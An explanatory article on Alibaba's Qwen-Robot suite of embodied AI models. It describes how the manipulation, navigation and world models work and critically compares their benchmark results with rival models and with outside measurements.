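# Alibaba's Qwen-Robot suite of embodied AI models

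## What is the Qwen-Robot suite, and what is it for?

The Qwen-Robot suite is a set of three AI models for robots from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Qwen-RobotManip moves robotic arms, Qwen-RobotNav steers mobile robots and vehicles, and Qwen-RobotWorld generates video of an action's likely results. All three extend Qwen, Alibaba's family of general models for text and images. They are examples of embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle.

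Alibaba launched the suite on 16 June 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba eyes physical world with its first suite of AI models* that Alibaba's research unit, Tongyi Lab, had developed it and that selected cloud customers were already piloting it. Chen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba. Justin Lin, then Qwen's technology lead, had announced a "small team for robotics and embodied AI" only in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s Qwen Technology Lead Sets Up In-House Robot AI Team* (2025).

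The Qwen team described each model in its own technical report and put a trial of the manipulation model online. It did not publish the weights that day, according to The Context's *Qwen Ships a Robot Foundation Model Suite* (2026). Weights are the learned numbers that outsiders need to run a model themselves.

Qwen models could already describe a scene and reason about it. The Qwen-Robot suite is an attempt to turn that ability into physical control. The team summarized this purpose as "seeing is not acting" in its launch post, the opening of which appears in PyoSignal's *Qwen-Robot Suite* (2026).

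### One request, three models

Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot with an arm to find a mug and bring it. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can already break the request into steps: go to the kitchen, look for the mug, pick it up, come back. But these steps are text, and the robot's motors need numerical commands. According to The Context, the launch post made the same point using the example of a red cup and a shelf. In Alibaba's design, a general Qwen model does the planning and calls the robot models as tools through connecting software called Qwen-RobotClaw.

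To look for the mug, the planner calls Qwen-RobotNav. The model takes in an instruction and the robot's past and current camera images, and outputs eight waypoints, each a planned position (two coordinates) and heading (an angle) on the path ahead. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the model plans again. Alibaba calls this a vision-language navigation (VLN) model. Strictly, VLN means using camera images to move through a space by following directions given in words, such as "leave the hall, turn left at the fridge". According to the Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), the model also searches for objects, follows moving targets and plans paths for cars.

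Once the robot stands at the table, the planner calls Qwen-RobotManip. This is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model with an extra network that outputs robot movements. It takes images from one or more cameras, an instruction such as "pick up the mug", and the arm's current position. From these it predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of movements predicted together. The chunk specifies how the arm's joints or its end-effector (the gripper or hand at the end of the arm) should move, and how far the gripper should open.

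Qwen-RobotWorld is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action but does not itself move a robot. The Qwen team's *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) defines such a model as *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the present state of the scene, *a*ₜ is the action, and *f* is the rule the model has to learn. In Qwen-RobotWorld, the states are video images and the action is a sentence. Given a picture of the table and the words "the gripper grasps the mug and lifts it", the model generates a video of the lift. The team proposes using such videos to add to the training data for robot models, to test those models without a robot, and to guide the choice of action. Qwen-RobotWorld might therefore help train the model that grasps the mug, months before the robot picks it up.

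The whole errand is harder than one of Alibaba's own examples. In Mid-East.Info's *Entering the Physical AI Era*, which reads like the company's press release, a planner and Qwen-RobotNav check whether someone left a green umbrella in a coffee shop. The robot has to go there, look, and come back with an answer, but it doesn't have to pick up the umbrella.

The table gives the size of each model in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

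| Model | Base model | Size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion parameters, plus a small action network | Action chunks for arms and grippers |
| Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen3-VL | Versions from 2 to 8 billion | Eight waypoints |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion, plus a 20-billion video network | Video |

The suite is therefore three separate networks, each built on a different release of Qwen. All three take instructions in ordinary language. Qwen-RobotWorld is several times larger than the other two, and most of it is the network that generates the video. The team froze Qwen-RobotWorld's base model, so training changed only the parts around it.

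### Why skill with text and images does not carry over to movement

General models have been getting better at handling robots, but slowly. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave several of them low-level control of a robot arm. The newer ones were better at reaching for, touching and grasping objects, but still completed the full task only 0 to 5.5% of the time. They were more successful when they could pass the movement to ready-made robot models, including VLAs. That result supports the kind of division of labour Alibaba chose, but it isn't evidence of how good Alibaba's own models are.

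One reason for the gap is a shortage of examples. Language models learned from the text of the internet, which costs little to collect, but no comparable record of movement exists. Much of the available robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real arm through a task while a computer records it, and people tend to collect it in a few similar settings. For Qwen-RobotManip, the team gathered nine open collections of robot recordings, and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) puts their total at about 11,400 hours. More than 3,600 of those hours were simulated, which leaves under 8,000 hours on physical machines. That is less than one year of continuous recording for all the arms, objects and rooms that a general model ought to handle.

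The recordings are also incompatible, because the way movement is recorded depends on the robot's body. Roboticists call each body, with its own arms, joints, grippers and cameras, an embodiment. Datasets for arms hold joint angles or gripper positions, datasets for cars hold steering commands and speeds, and datasets for indoor robots hold headings. Even when two arms appear on camera to lift a mug the same way, their logs can contain quite different numbers.

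The Qwen team found that datasets used different conventions for joint angles even when the robot model was the same. It also found recordings with mismatched timestamps. A command should be recorded before the movement it causes, or at the same moment. In the data from one family of arms in the RoboMIND collection, 81% of the episodes failed a check of this timing, and the team discarded them.

More data of this sort does not automatically make a better model. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* says that incompatible recordings interfere with one another when a model trains on all of them together. Much of the work on the suite therefore went into converting recordings into a common form. For Qwen-RobotManip, the team rewrote gripper movements as they would appear from the camera, so that motions that look alike have similar numbers. For Qwen-RobotWorld, it turned every action into a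 sentence.

### Making a movement out of noise

A language model writes by choosing tokens, which are small units of text, one at a time from a fixed list. A movement instead consists of continuous numbers, such as distances and angles, and a video consists of many more. Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotWorld both use a diffusion transformer, a network that turns random noise into an output in several steps.

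Qwen-RobotManip learns to do this by flow matching, a training method in which the network learns the direction from noise to the correct output. During training a computer takes a correct movement *a* from a recording, draws random noise *ε*, and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *t a*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the correct movement). The network receives the mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the arm's state, and has to predict the direction *a* − *ε*.

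For example, suppose the gripper should move 6 centimetres forward and the noise is −2. Halfway between them, at *t* = 0.5, the mixture is 2, and the network should predict the direction 6 − (−2) = 8. When the trained model runs on a robot, there is no correct answer to mix in, so it starts from fresh noise, say −2 again, and takes four steps, the number Qwen-RobotManip uses. Each step adds a quarter of the predicted direction, which moves the value from −2 to 0, then 2, 4 and 6. A real action chunk contains many numbers covering many moments, and the predicted directions are never this exact.

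Starting from noise is useful because a task often has several good solutions. For example, a gripper can take a mug by the handle or by the rim. A network that learns to give a single direct answer may aim between the two and miss the mug, whereas different noise can lead to different good grasps. Qwen-RobotNav instead uses a small network at the end of the model to calculate the eight waypoints directly, and training reduces the squared distance between those waypoints and the recorded path.

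### What a robot score measures

Most scores for robot models come from simulators, which are programs that calculate how objects and robots move from rules that people wrote. A team can run thousands of attempts in a simulator without damaging real objects. A world model such as Qwen-RobotWorld instead learned its rules from video. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, developers train a substantial share of robot models in simulators and evaluate virtually all of them there. Simulated scores don't establish how well a model will perform on a real robot, and The Context treated the share of the score that carries over as one of the two numbers to watch for this suite.

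Fine-tuning a model before a test also affects its score. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on data from one setting, such as fifty demonstrations from one workshop. The team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on each benchmark's demonstrations before testing it on that benchmark, but reported its main results for Qwen-RobotNav without task-specific fine-tuning. A zero-shot test is stricter and allows no training examples of the task or robot being tested. A high zero-shot score is therefore harder to get than the same score after fine-tuning.

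In the manipulation tests, the main model compared with Qwen-RobotManip is π0.5, a VLA that the American company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. It is the baseline because it was also trained on a large amount of robot data, and because the Qwen team included it in every test of unfamiliar conditions that the team summarised.

A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. Some benchmarks also give a partial-credit score, so a robot that opens the cupboard and picks up the mug but then drops it still gets some credit. The two measures can differ widely. On the long, many-step tasks of EBench, a simulated household benchmark, π0.5 had a success rate of 18.1% and a partial-credit score of 39. The success rate matters most to the person waiting for the mug, while the partial-credit score is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a failing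 model is close to succeeding.

The largest differences come from the choice of test conditions. In-distribution tests use scenes and tasks that resemble the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use scenes, instructions or robots that differ from it. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes the example of StarVLA, a model without large-scale training on robot data. After fine-tuning in tidy simulated scenes with a plain white background, StarVLA succeeded in 58.1% of attempts in scenes of the same kind. When the testers changed the background, lighting, clutter and table height together, the rate fell to 10.6%. The Qwen team argues that OOD tests are the right measure for a general robot model, which seems right if the robot has to work in unfamiliar places, such as a kitchen it hasn't seen before.

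### Alibaba's claim to lead

In press text published by Mid-East.Info, Alibaba claims "industry-leading performance across dozens of authoritative robotics benchmarks" for the three models. Alibaba names only one of these benchmarks in that sentence, RoboChallenge, which tests models on real robots.

The technical reports make narrower claims than "industry-leading", and the claims differ by model. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* describes its results as "state-of-the-art or competitive", which allows for some tests where another model is ahead. The Qwen-RobotWorld report lists the model as first overall on two benchmarks, EWMBench and DreamGen Bench. On WorldModelBench, it lists the model as third overall and first among open-source models.

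A model can rank first and still be unreliable. *Alibaba Unveils Qwen’s First Suite of AI Models for Robots* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Qwen-RobotManip came first in RoboChallenge's generalist track, in which one model has to handle all of the tasks, with a success rate of 45%.

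## How does Qwen-RobotManip turn images and instructions into arm movements?

Qwen-RobotManip consists of two networks. The larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, is a general vision-language model that takes in the camera images and the instruction. The smaller one, a diffusion transformer that the Qwen team calls the action expert, outputs the movement. The team trained the two together, using errors in the predicted movements to adjust both. About a tenth of the training data was ordinary images and text, which helps the vision-language model keep its general skills.

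For example, suppose a Franka Panda, a common research arm with seven joints, is fitted with a two-fingered gripper. One camera stands beside the table and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. The instruction is "pick up the mug".

### From images to an action chunk

Qwen3.5-4B cuts each image into patches and turns the patches into tokens. It combines these with the instruction's tokens in one sequence, which passes through the model's layers. In these layers, information passes between tokens, so the token for "mug" can draw on the patches that show one. The last layer produces a list of 2,560 numbers for each token. Qwen-RobotManip sends these numbers straight to the action expert instead of using them to choose the next word, as a chatbot would.

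The action expert works on its own sequence, which consists of a token for the arm's current state followed by the tokens of the action chunk. The action tokens start as pure noise. The sequence passes through 10 blocks. In each block, the state and action tokens first exchange information, which helps keep the parts of the movement consistent with each other. They then draw on the output of Qwen3.5-4B, and a small network processes the result.

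The blocks alternate, with five drawing only on the image tokens and the other five only on the language tokens. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, this lets the action expert relate the movement to the scene and to the instruction separately at each stage.

The team tried two other ways of connecting the networks. One gave the action expert information from every layer of the vision-language model, and the other put the last layer's tokens into the same sequence as the action tokens. The team compared the three designs on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as camera position and lighting. The chosen design succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, the every-layer design in 86.4%, and the single-sequence design in 87.0%. These differences are small, and a better argument for the chosen design is that it needed the least computation.

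### Four steps from noise to a movement

Before training, the team rescaled the recorded quantities so nearly all values fell between −1 and 1. For example, if an arm's sideways movements ranged from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right, 0.8 would mean 8 centimetres to the right.

The action expert starts from noise and moves towards the correct action in four steps, as in the earlier flow-matching example. If the noise is −0.4 and the correct action is 0.8, the direction is 1.2, so each step adds 0.3.

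One step of 1.2 would have worked just as well here, because the direction never changes. Several steps become useful when the recordings contain more than one good movement. If an obstacle stands in the way, for example, the people recording the demonstrations might go right (0.8) half the time and left (−0.8) the other half. The starting noise doesn't indicate which side to choose. Training penalizes squared errors, so the best first prediction points to their average, 0, and a single full step would steer the arm into the obstacle.

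With four steps, a perfectly trained network starting from −0.4 would move to −0.30, then −0.23, then −0.25, and finally −0.79. The early steps move toward the middle, and the last one moves far to the left. A different starting value could have led to the right. A real chunk involves many such choices at once, so the number of steps can matter a lot.

The team weighted the training towards the early, noisy stage, so about 65% of the training mixtures contain more noise than movement. It also saved computation by using the output of each pass through Qwen3.5-4B eight times, with fresh noise and a fresh mixing proportion each time. The same arrangement saves computation when the model controls a robot, because the large network runs once per decision and only the small one repeats.

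### Eighty numbers for every robot

This procedure works across many robots only if each number in the chunk means the same thing for every robot, which is often not the case in mixed robot data. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The same position in π0's action vector may hold the gripper's width for an arm with six joints and a wrist joint for an arm with seven. A model that trains on both arms has to learn both meanings.

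Qwen-RobotManip represents both the state (where the arm is) and the action (where it should go) as a list of 80 numbers, in which every quantity has a fixed place. Each of two arms has a block of 29 places, and the other 22 are reserved for quantities such as the speed of a mobile base. The table shows which places the Franka fills.

| Quantity | Places in the list | Used in the Franka's state | Used in the Franka's action |
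|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| End-effector position | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| End-effector rotation | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gripper | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joints of a multi-fingered hand | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Second arm | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 17 | 14 |

A two-armed robot fills both blocks, and a robot with fingers also fills the places for hand joints.

The state represents rotation with six numbers and the action with three. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes both formats. The six numbers are the first two columns of a rotation matrix, a grid of nine numbers that records where the gripper's three axes point. The third column can be calculated from the other two. The action's three numbers form a vector that points along the axis of the turn, and its length gives the angle.

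Six numbers are more than a rotation needs, but they change smoothly as the gripper turns, whereas an angle can jump from 179 to −179 degrees after a tiny movement. The turns within one action chunk are usually small and stay far from that jump, which may be why the team used only three numbers for them.

The unused places contain zeros, and these could mislead the model during training. A zero in the second arm's block means that the Franka has no second arm, whereas a zero from a two-armed robot can be a real measurement. The team therefore gives each place a mask value *m*, which is 1 if the place holds real data and 0 if it doesn't. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is then an average over the real data alone:

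loss = Σ *m* (prediction − target)² / Σ *m*

If the squared error is 0.25 in each of the Franka's 14 action numbers and zero in the 66 empty places, the average over all 80 is about 0.04, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The masked average covers only the 14 filled places, so it is 0.25. Dividing by the number of filled places also gives a one-armed robot the same weight in training as a two-armed one.

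The mask also excludes any moment that the team's data checks flagged as abnormal, along with every later moment in that chunk. The team also trained the model on videos of people using their hands, and in these the mask excludes a hand from the moment it leaves the picture.

The action describes the same movement both as a target angle for each joint and as a change in the end-effector's position and rotation. The robot's operators choose which to use. Joint angles are direct, but they depend on the arm, because the same seven angles put the grippers of two different arms in different places. The shared list keeps joint angles separate from other quantities, but it doesn't make them equivalent across robots. The end-effector's movement is therefore the better candidate for sharing skills between robots.

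### Measuring movement along the camera's axes

End-effector movements pose a separate problem because the numbers that describe them depend on the axes used to measure them. Chen and Yang's team found datasets with similar grippers whose axes point in different directions. Some datasets also record the gripper's position at a point between the fingertips, while others record it where the gripper joins the arm.

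Suppose a camera's axes point right in the image, down in the image, and away from the camera. Gripper A's axes match the camera's. Gripper B has the same shape, but its first axis points down in the image and its second points left. Both grippers move 5 centimetres to the right.

| | Gripper A | Gripper B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured along the gripper's own axes | (5, 0, 0) | (0, −5, 0) |
| Measured along the camera's axes | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |

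Two grippers can make movements that look identical on video but have different coordinates when measured along each gripper's own axes. The coordinates match when measured along the camera's axes, so Qwen-RobotManip uses those axes to learn and predict end-effector movements. This expresses the action in the same frame of reference as the image that the vision-language model receives.

The conversion uses a rotation matrix *R*, which turns the gripper's axes into the camera's. If Δ*t* is the displacement along the gripper's own axes and Δ*R* is the gripper's turn, the model predicts:

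displacement = *R* Δ*t*

rotation = *R* Δ*R* *R*ᵀ

For gripper B, the rows of *R* are (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying *R* by (0, −5, 0) gives (5, 0, 0), as in the table. From right to left in the rotation formula, *R*ᵀ converts from the camera's axes to the gripper's, Δ*R* applies the turn, and *R* converts back. In the three-number format, the converted turn is *R* times the rotation vector, the same calculation as for displacements.

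Before the robot moves, its software reverses the conversion by turning the predicted displacement from the camera's axes into those of the robot's base. It then adds the result to the gripper's current position. This requires an accurate measurement of the camera's orientation, but the camera's position matters less. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) derives this by subtracting the gripper's starting position from its target position, which cancels out the camera's own position. Sliding the camera half a metre to the side therefore wouldn't change how a predicted movement is converted. If the camera turned by 5 degrees and the software still used the old orientation, a 5-centimetre movement would end about 4 millimetres off.

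The team considered a more complete formula that also includes the distance between the gripper and the camera. This removes every difference in how datasets define a gripper, but it also makes rotation show up as displacement. If the camera is a metre away and the gripper turns by 10 degrees on the spot, the formula can give a displacement of 17 centimetres. Any error in the camera's measured pose then distorts this large displacement. Chen and colleagues had already dropped the distance for this reason, and their first author, Anzhe Chen, is also a core contributor to Qwen-RobotManip.

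The simpler formula corrects for the direction of a gripper's axes but not for the point from which a dataset measures its position. If a gripper turns 10 degrees around its fingertips, a point between the fingertips stays still, but a point 15 centimetres further back moves by 2.6 centimetres. The Qwen team partly addresses this by correcting constant offsets in the data before training.

When a robot has several cameras, the team randomly picks a reference camera during training to supply the axes. For a one-armed robot, this can be any outside camera or the one on the wrist. Two arms either share a camera or each use their own wrist camera. The action expert receives the pose of the reference camera and the pose of the camera that each image token came from. It uses only the relation between the two, so a dataset can put the origin of its coordinates anywhere. If a recording lacks camera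 measurements, a flag switches the action expert to movements relative to the robot's base.

In the team's experiments, camera-frame movement helped the model benefit from more data and transfer skills between robots. But the team used joint control to drive the robots in its RoboChallenge entry, Alibaba's best-known real-world result.

Later systems measure movements differently. *H-VLA* (2026) also uses the camera's axes, but measures each movement from the previous moment, whereas Qwen-RobotManip measures the whole chunk from its starting pose. *Pixel* (2026), a system for mobile robots with two arms, starts each chunk by setting up a new coordinate frame similar to that of the robot's base. Its developers argue that this stays precise over long movements and works for both human and robot demonstrations.

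### A prompt that describes the robot

Even with shared numbers, two robots can need different movements for the same task. One may be slower, or its camera may face the arm from across the table. The team therefore adds a short description to the instruction. It has five fields:

- the robot's type
- the task, such as taking a toy off the table and putting it on a mat
- the speed, given as the length of the whole episode in time steps, in bins of 500
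- the number of frames per second
- whether the camera is on the arm's side or the opposite side

An episode of 1,000 steps at 30 frames per second lasts about 33 seconds. During training, the team randomly left out the robot's type, the speed and the frame rate 15% of the time, so that the model would still work with an incomplete description.

The team tested the prompt on RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, the simulated test of altered scenes where StarVLA fell to 10.6%. They used an early version of Qwen-RobotManip with less training data, so the scores are comparable only with one another. The table gives success rates in percent.

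| Version | Denoising steps | Tidy scenes | Altered scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description of the robot | 4 | 71.2 | 54.2 | 62.7 |
| Learned code for each robot | 4 | 70.2 | 52.1 | 61.2 |
| Description in ordinary language | 4 | 71.7 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Structured prompt | 4 | 73.4 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Structured prompt and history | 4 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 63.3 |
| Structured prompt and history | 10 | 80.1 | 61.6 | 70.9 |
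| Structured prompt and history | 20 | 79.8 | 62.1 | 71.0 |

The structured prompt raised the average by 3.2 points. A learned code, which identifies the robot but contains no timing information, made the model slightly worse. The team credits the frame-rate field for the improvement. But the team lists the same frame rate for the plain-language description, which helped much less, so the experiment doesn't establish which part of the structured prompt caused the improvement.

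### A variant that takes in its own recent actions

A fixed description can't capture everything about how a robot behaves, since two arms of the same type may respond at different speeds or approach an object differently. So the team built a second variant, Qwen-RobotManip-Context, which also receives a record of what the robot has just done. This record is one past chunk of observations and actions, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotManip*.

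The record contains the earlier camera images, the state of the arm at that time, and the movements that followed. The earlier images come before the current ones in Qwen3.5-4B's input sequence. Two small networks turn the earlier state and movements into tokens, which go at the end of the sequence. Qwen3.5-4B can then relate the robot's past behaviour to the scene and the instruction. The team also considered sending the past states and movements directly to the action expert, which would have kept the sequence shorter but prevented the vision-language model from using them.

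Training on the most recent chunk would have let the model get a low training error by copying the last movement, without learning anything about the robot. Robot movements are smooth, so an arm that was moving down towards a mug will probably continue down. On a real arm, copying is harmful. If the gripper has just closed on empty air, for example, repeating the last movement won't pick up the mug.

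The team prevents this by taking the past chunk from a random point in the episode during training. The chunk may then come from a quite different stage of the task, where copying doesn't help. The robot's general way of moving, such as its speed and how it grasps, still carries over. According to the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, models trained without random sampling had low training errors but performed poorly on tasks. When running on a robot, the model always receives the most recent history.

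The history helped only after the team increased the number of denoising steps, which turn noise into movement. With four steps, the average was 63.3%, lower than the 65.9% without history, and the arm moved jerkily. With 10 steps, the average rose to 70.9%, and 20 steps added almost nothing. According to the team, history makes the range of possible movements more complicated, so four steps are too coarse to follow it. The obstacle example is similar, since much of the choice there happens in the last step.

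The team doesn't list a result for the model without history at 10 steps, so the table alone doesn't show whether the extra steps contributed to the 5-point gain. The team does report that four steps were already enough for that model. If that's right, the gain comes from the history.

Results from the finished models support the idea that the history helps the model adjust to a robot. On LIBERO-Plus, the variant's largest gain came when the arm started from an unfamiliar position, where it succeeded 83.9% of the time, against 75.5% for the standard model. But it scored about two points lower than the standard model on two simulated household benchmarks, RoboCasa365 and EBench.

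The record is also too short to serve as a memory of the task. If the robot puts a mug in a cupboard and closes the door, one past chunk will soon contain no trace of the mug. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-RobotManip*, a rival model with 1.5 billion parameters, keeps 60 frames of history, which can cover up to a minute. To make this practical, it reuses earlier calculations, cutting the work per step from 125 trillion arithmetic operations to 3.3 trillion.

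Qwen-RobotManip-Context has another weakness at the start of an episode. Because the robot hasn't acted yet, the places for the past chunk contain only zeros, which resemble the record of an arm at rest. On real robots, the team saw the model hesitate before its first movement. The team therefore decided to release both variants, so that users who need a quick response can choose the one without history.

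## How well does Qwen-RobotManip do in Alibaba's own tests?

In the Qwen team's tests, Qwen-RobotManip had a higher overall score than π0.5 on every simulated benchmark and matched or beat it on every task with real robot arms. Its lead ranges from 1.5 percentage points on one benchmark to more than 20 on others. The team puts little weight on the small leads because it thinks the most common benchmarks can't distinguish a well-trained robot model from a weak one.

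### Benchmarks that almost every model passes

LIBERO is a widely used benchmark that simulates one robot arm at a table. The usual procedure is 50 attempts at each of 40 tasks, according to *WAMotor* (2026). Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 99.1% of the time. The Qwen team also fine-tuned a version that had skipped the earlier training on robot data, so it started with only Qwen3.5-4B's ability to process images and text. That version scored 98.2%, a difference of 18 successes over the usual 2,000 attempts.

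Results are similar on RoboTwin, which simulates 50 tasks for two arms. StarVLA, which has no large-scale robot pretraining, scored 85.7% in RoboTwin's easy mode, ahead of π0.5 at 82.7%. The team explains that the training and test scenes come from the same source, so a model can do well by repeating patterns it saw in fine-tuning. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), an outside evaluation, also found high and similar scores on LIBERO. Its six models scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, and several of the gaps between them were smaller than the variation between runs of a single model.

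RoboTwin-Clean2Rand separates the models much better. For each task, RoboTwin supplies 50 demonstrations in tidy scenes and 500 in varied scenes, according to *VLA-Δ* (2026). Clean2Rand allows fine-tuning only on the tidy-scene demonstrations, then tests the models with changes to the background, lighting, clutter and table height. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | Tidy scenes | All four changes together |
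|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | 71.6 | 22.6 |
| π0.5 | 73.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 73.2 | 62.6 |
| Qwen-RobotManip-Context | 84.7 | 69.4 |

The first three models are within two points of each other in tidy scenes. In altered scenes, pretraining on robot data raises Qwen's score by 40 points. Both Qwen versions had the same fine-tuning data, and if the team made the usual 100 attempts per task, chance would account for only a point or two of that gap. This is good evidence that the pretraining helps in unfamiliar scenes and that the standard tests don't show this benefit. Clutter caused most of the drop in scores. Adding distracting objects alone cut the version without pretraining to 24.6%, whereas new lighting left it at 70.7%.

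One comparison in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* overstates the effect of altered scenes. It describes StarVLA as falling from 85.7% on standard RoboTwin to 10.6% on Clean2Rand. StarVLA scored only 58.1% in tidy scenes after the Clean2Rand fine-tuning, so a large part of that fall probably comes from the smaller training set rather than the altered scenes.

### What the other tests change

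LIBERO-Plus keeps LIBERO's tasks but has 10,030 variants that change the camera's position, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects or the noise in the images. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that modest changes could lower a model's score from 95% to below 30%. π0 is an extreme case in the Qwen team's results, scoring 94.4% on ordinary LIBERO but 13.8% when the camera's position changed and 6.0% when the arm's starting position changed.

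RoboCasa365 simulates kitchen work. It tests 18 basic skills, then multi-step tasks that appear in the training data, and finally multi-step tasks that don't.

EBench has 26 tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels, in places such as bedrooms, supermarkets and factories. The test uses new backgrounds, objects and wordings, separately and together. Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *EBench* that the benchmark's training data already varies all three. A model therefore has to handle new examples of changes it has already practised, which demands less than Clean2Rand does.

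The Qwen team created the fifth test, RoboTwin-IF, which measures whether a model follows the instruction when the scene allows several actions. The table shows the overall success rates, in percent, for all five tests.

| Test | Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen-RobotManip-Context | π0.5 | Strongest other rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | 89.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 (Being-H0.7) |
| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, all changes | 62.6 | 69.4 | 47.9 | 36.0 (Abot-M0) |
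| RoboCasa365 | 35.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 33.2 (RLDX-1) |
| EBench | 45.6 | 43.6 | 27.1 | 23.9 (InternVLA-A1) |
| RoboTwin-IF | 72.2 | 72.0 | 49.6 | 29.4 (StarVLA) |

No single model achieved all the scores Alibaba advertises. Alibaba Cloud takes the figures for LIBERO-Plus and Clean2Rand from the variant with history, and those for RoboCasa365 and EBench from the standard model. The standard model still beats π0.5 on all five tests, but by 4.6 points instead of 7.0 on LIBERO-Plus, and by 14.7 instead of 21.5 on Clean2Rand. Differences of about a point mean little, because another part of the Qwen team's report gives different scores for the standard model, 90.1% on LIBERO-Plus and 71.6% on RoboTwin-IF.

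The detailed LIBERO-Plus results suggest that robot pretraining helped most when the camera moved or the arm started somewhere else. Without it, the model scored 70.4% against the full model's 87.2% when the camera moved, and 44.9% against 75.5% when the arm's starting position changed. The gaps were much smaller under new lighting (95.8% against 96.6%) and new backgrounds (95.5% against 97.7%). This makes sense, since ordinary pictures can teach a model to recognize a mug in dim light, but not how to move an arm from an awkward position.

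On RoboCasa365, Qwen-RobotManip's lead over its strongest rival, RLDX-1, is small and inconsistent. RLDX-1 had a higher success rate on the multi-step tasks that appear in training, at 27.5% against 20.1%. Qwen-RobotManip did better on new multi-step tasks, at 14.9% against 5.4%. Alibaba Cloud advertises this as three times the next best score, which is about right, but the model still failed more than five times out of six.

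The EBench lead is the least certain, because other researchers got much better results from the same rival, π0.5. Gao's team fine-tuned π0.5 on EBench's training data and measured a success rate of 41.0%, whereas the Qwen team lists 27.1%. Qwen-RobotManip's lead would shrink from 18.5 points to 4.6 against the higher figure. Differences in fine-tuning are a more likely cause of the gap than the selection of test episodes or chance. The two teams may have used different selections, as the Qwen team's 794 episodes match the total of Gao's three sets, some of which use familiar objects. But π0.5 scored between 39.8% and 44.9% on each of those sets, so the selection can't explain the gap. Chance can't explain it either, since Gao's team ran each model three times and the test results for π0.5 varied by only about a point.

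The other comparison that can be checked against an outside result, the one with Abot-M0, is better supported. The Qwen team lists 80.5% for Abot-M0 on LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) measured 80.0% for a version built on Qwen3.5-4B.

### When the picture gives away the task

On LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, the full model scored 85.6%, slightly below the 88.1% scored by the version without robot pretraining. A high score here can be misleading, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores the instruction, and Fei and colleagues found that models tended to ignore it completely.

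Fine-tuning can cause this. Suppose that whenever a drawer and a block appear in the training scenes, the instruction is to put the block in the drawer. The model can then predict the movement from the image alone, so its training error can fall even if it ignores the words. If someone later asks the robot to leave the block and close the drawer, it may put the block in anyway. The Qwen team calls this "VLA-to-VA degradation", because the model keeps vision and action but loses language.

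The team built RoboTwin-IF to detect the problem. Each scene offers several possible actions, and only the instruction determines which is correct. The team fine-tuned all the models on RoboTwin's tidy scenes and then tested them with sentence patterns it had kept out of training. Success rates are in percent.

| Task | Qwen-RobotManip | π0.5 | StarVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the named object out of four | 79 | 44 | 11 |
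| Put one object beside or on top of another | 57 | 20 | 13 |
| Open a drawer and put a microphone inside | 42 | 15 | 0 |
| Press a stapler or move it onto a pad | 90 | 92 | 49 |
| Ring a bell, press a stapler or pick up an object | 93 | 66 | 74 |

Picking up one of the four objects at random would succeed at most a quarter of the time on the first task. Qwen-RobotManip scores far above that, so it must be using the instruction. StarVLA's 49% on the stapler task is close to what a model would get by doing the same thing every time, if the two instructions are equally common. The low scores on the drawer task are harder to interpret, because a robot can understand the instruction and still fail to open the drawer.

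The Qwen team designed both this benchmark and the model that leads it, so an independent repeat would be valuable. That is difficult without the weights, and *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026) still listed Qwen-RobotManip among the models with no public weights in October 2026. Scores on the Qwen team's benchmark aren't comparable with scores on another benchmark that is also called RoboTwin-IF. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes that other benchmark as unreleased and organises it around six kinds of language variation, whereas the Qwen team's has five groups of tasks.

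### Keeping other data in the mix

The Qwen team tracked Qwen-RobotManip's score on RoboTwin-IF during fine-tuning. When the model was trained only on the tidy RoboTwin scenes, its score first rose well above π0.5's and then fell steadily. A developer who kept training to get smoother movements could therefore end up with a robot that follows instructions less well.

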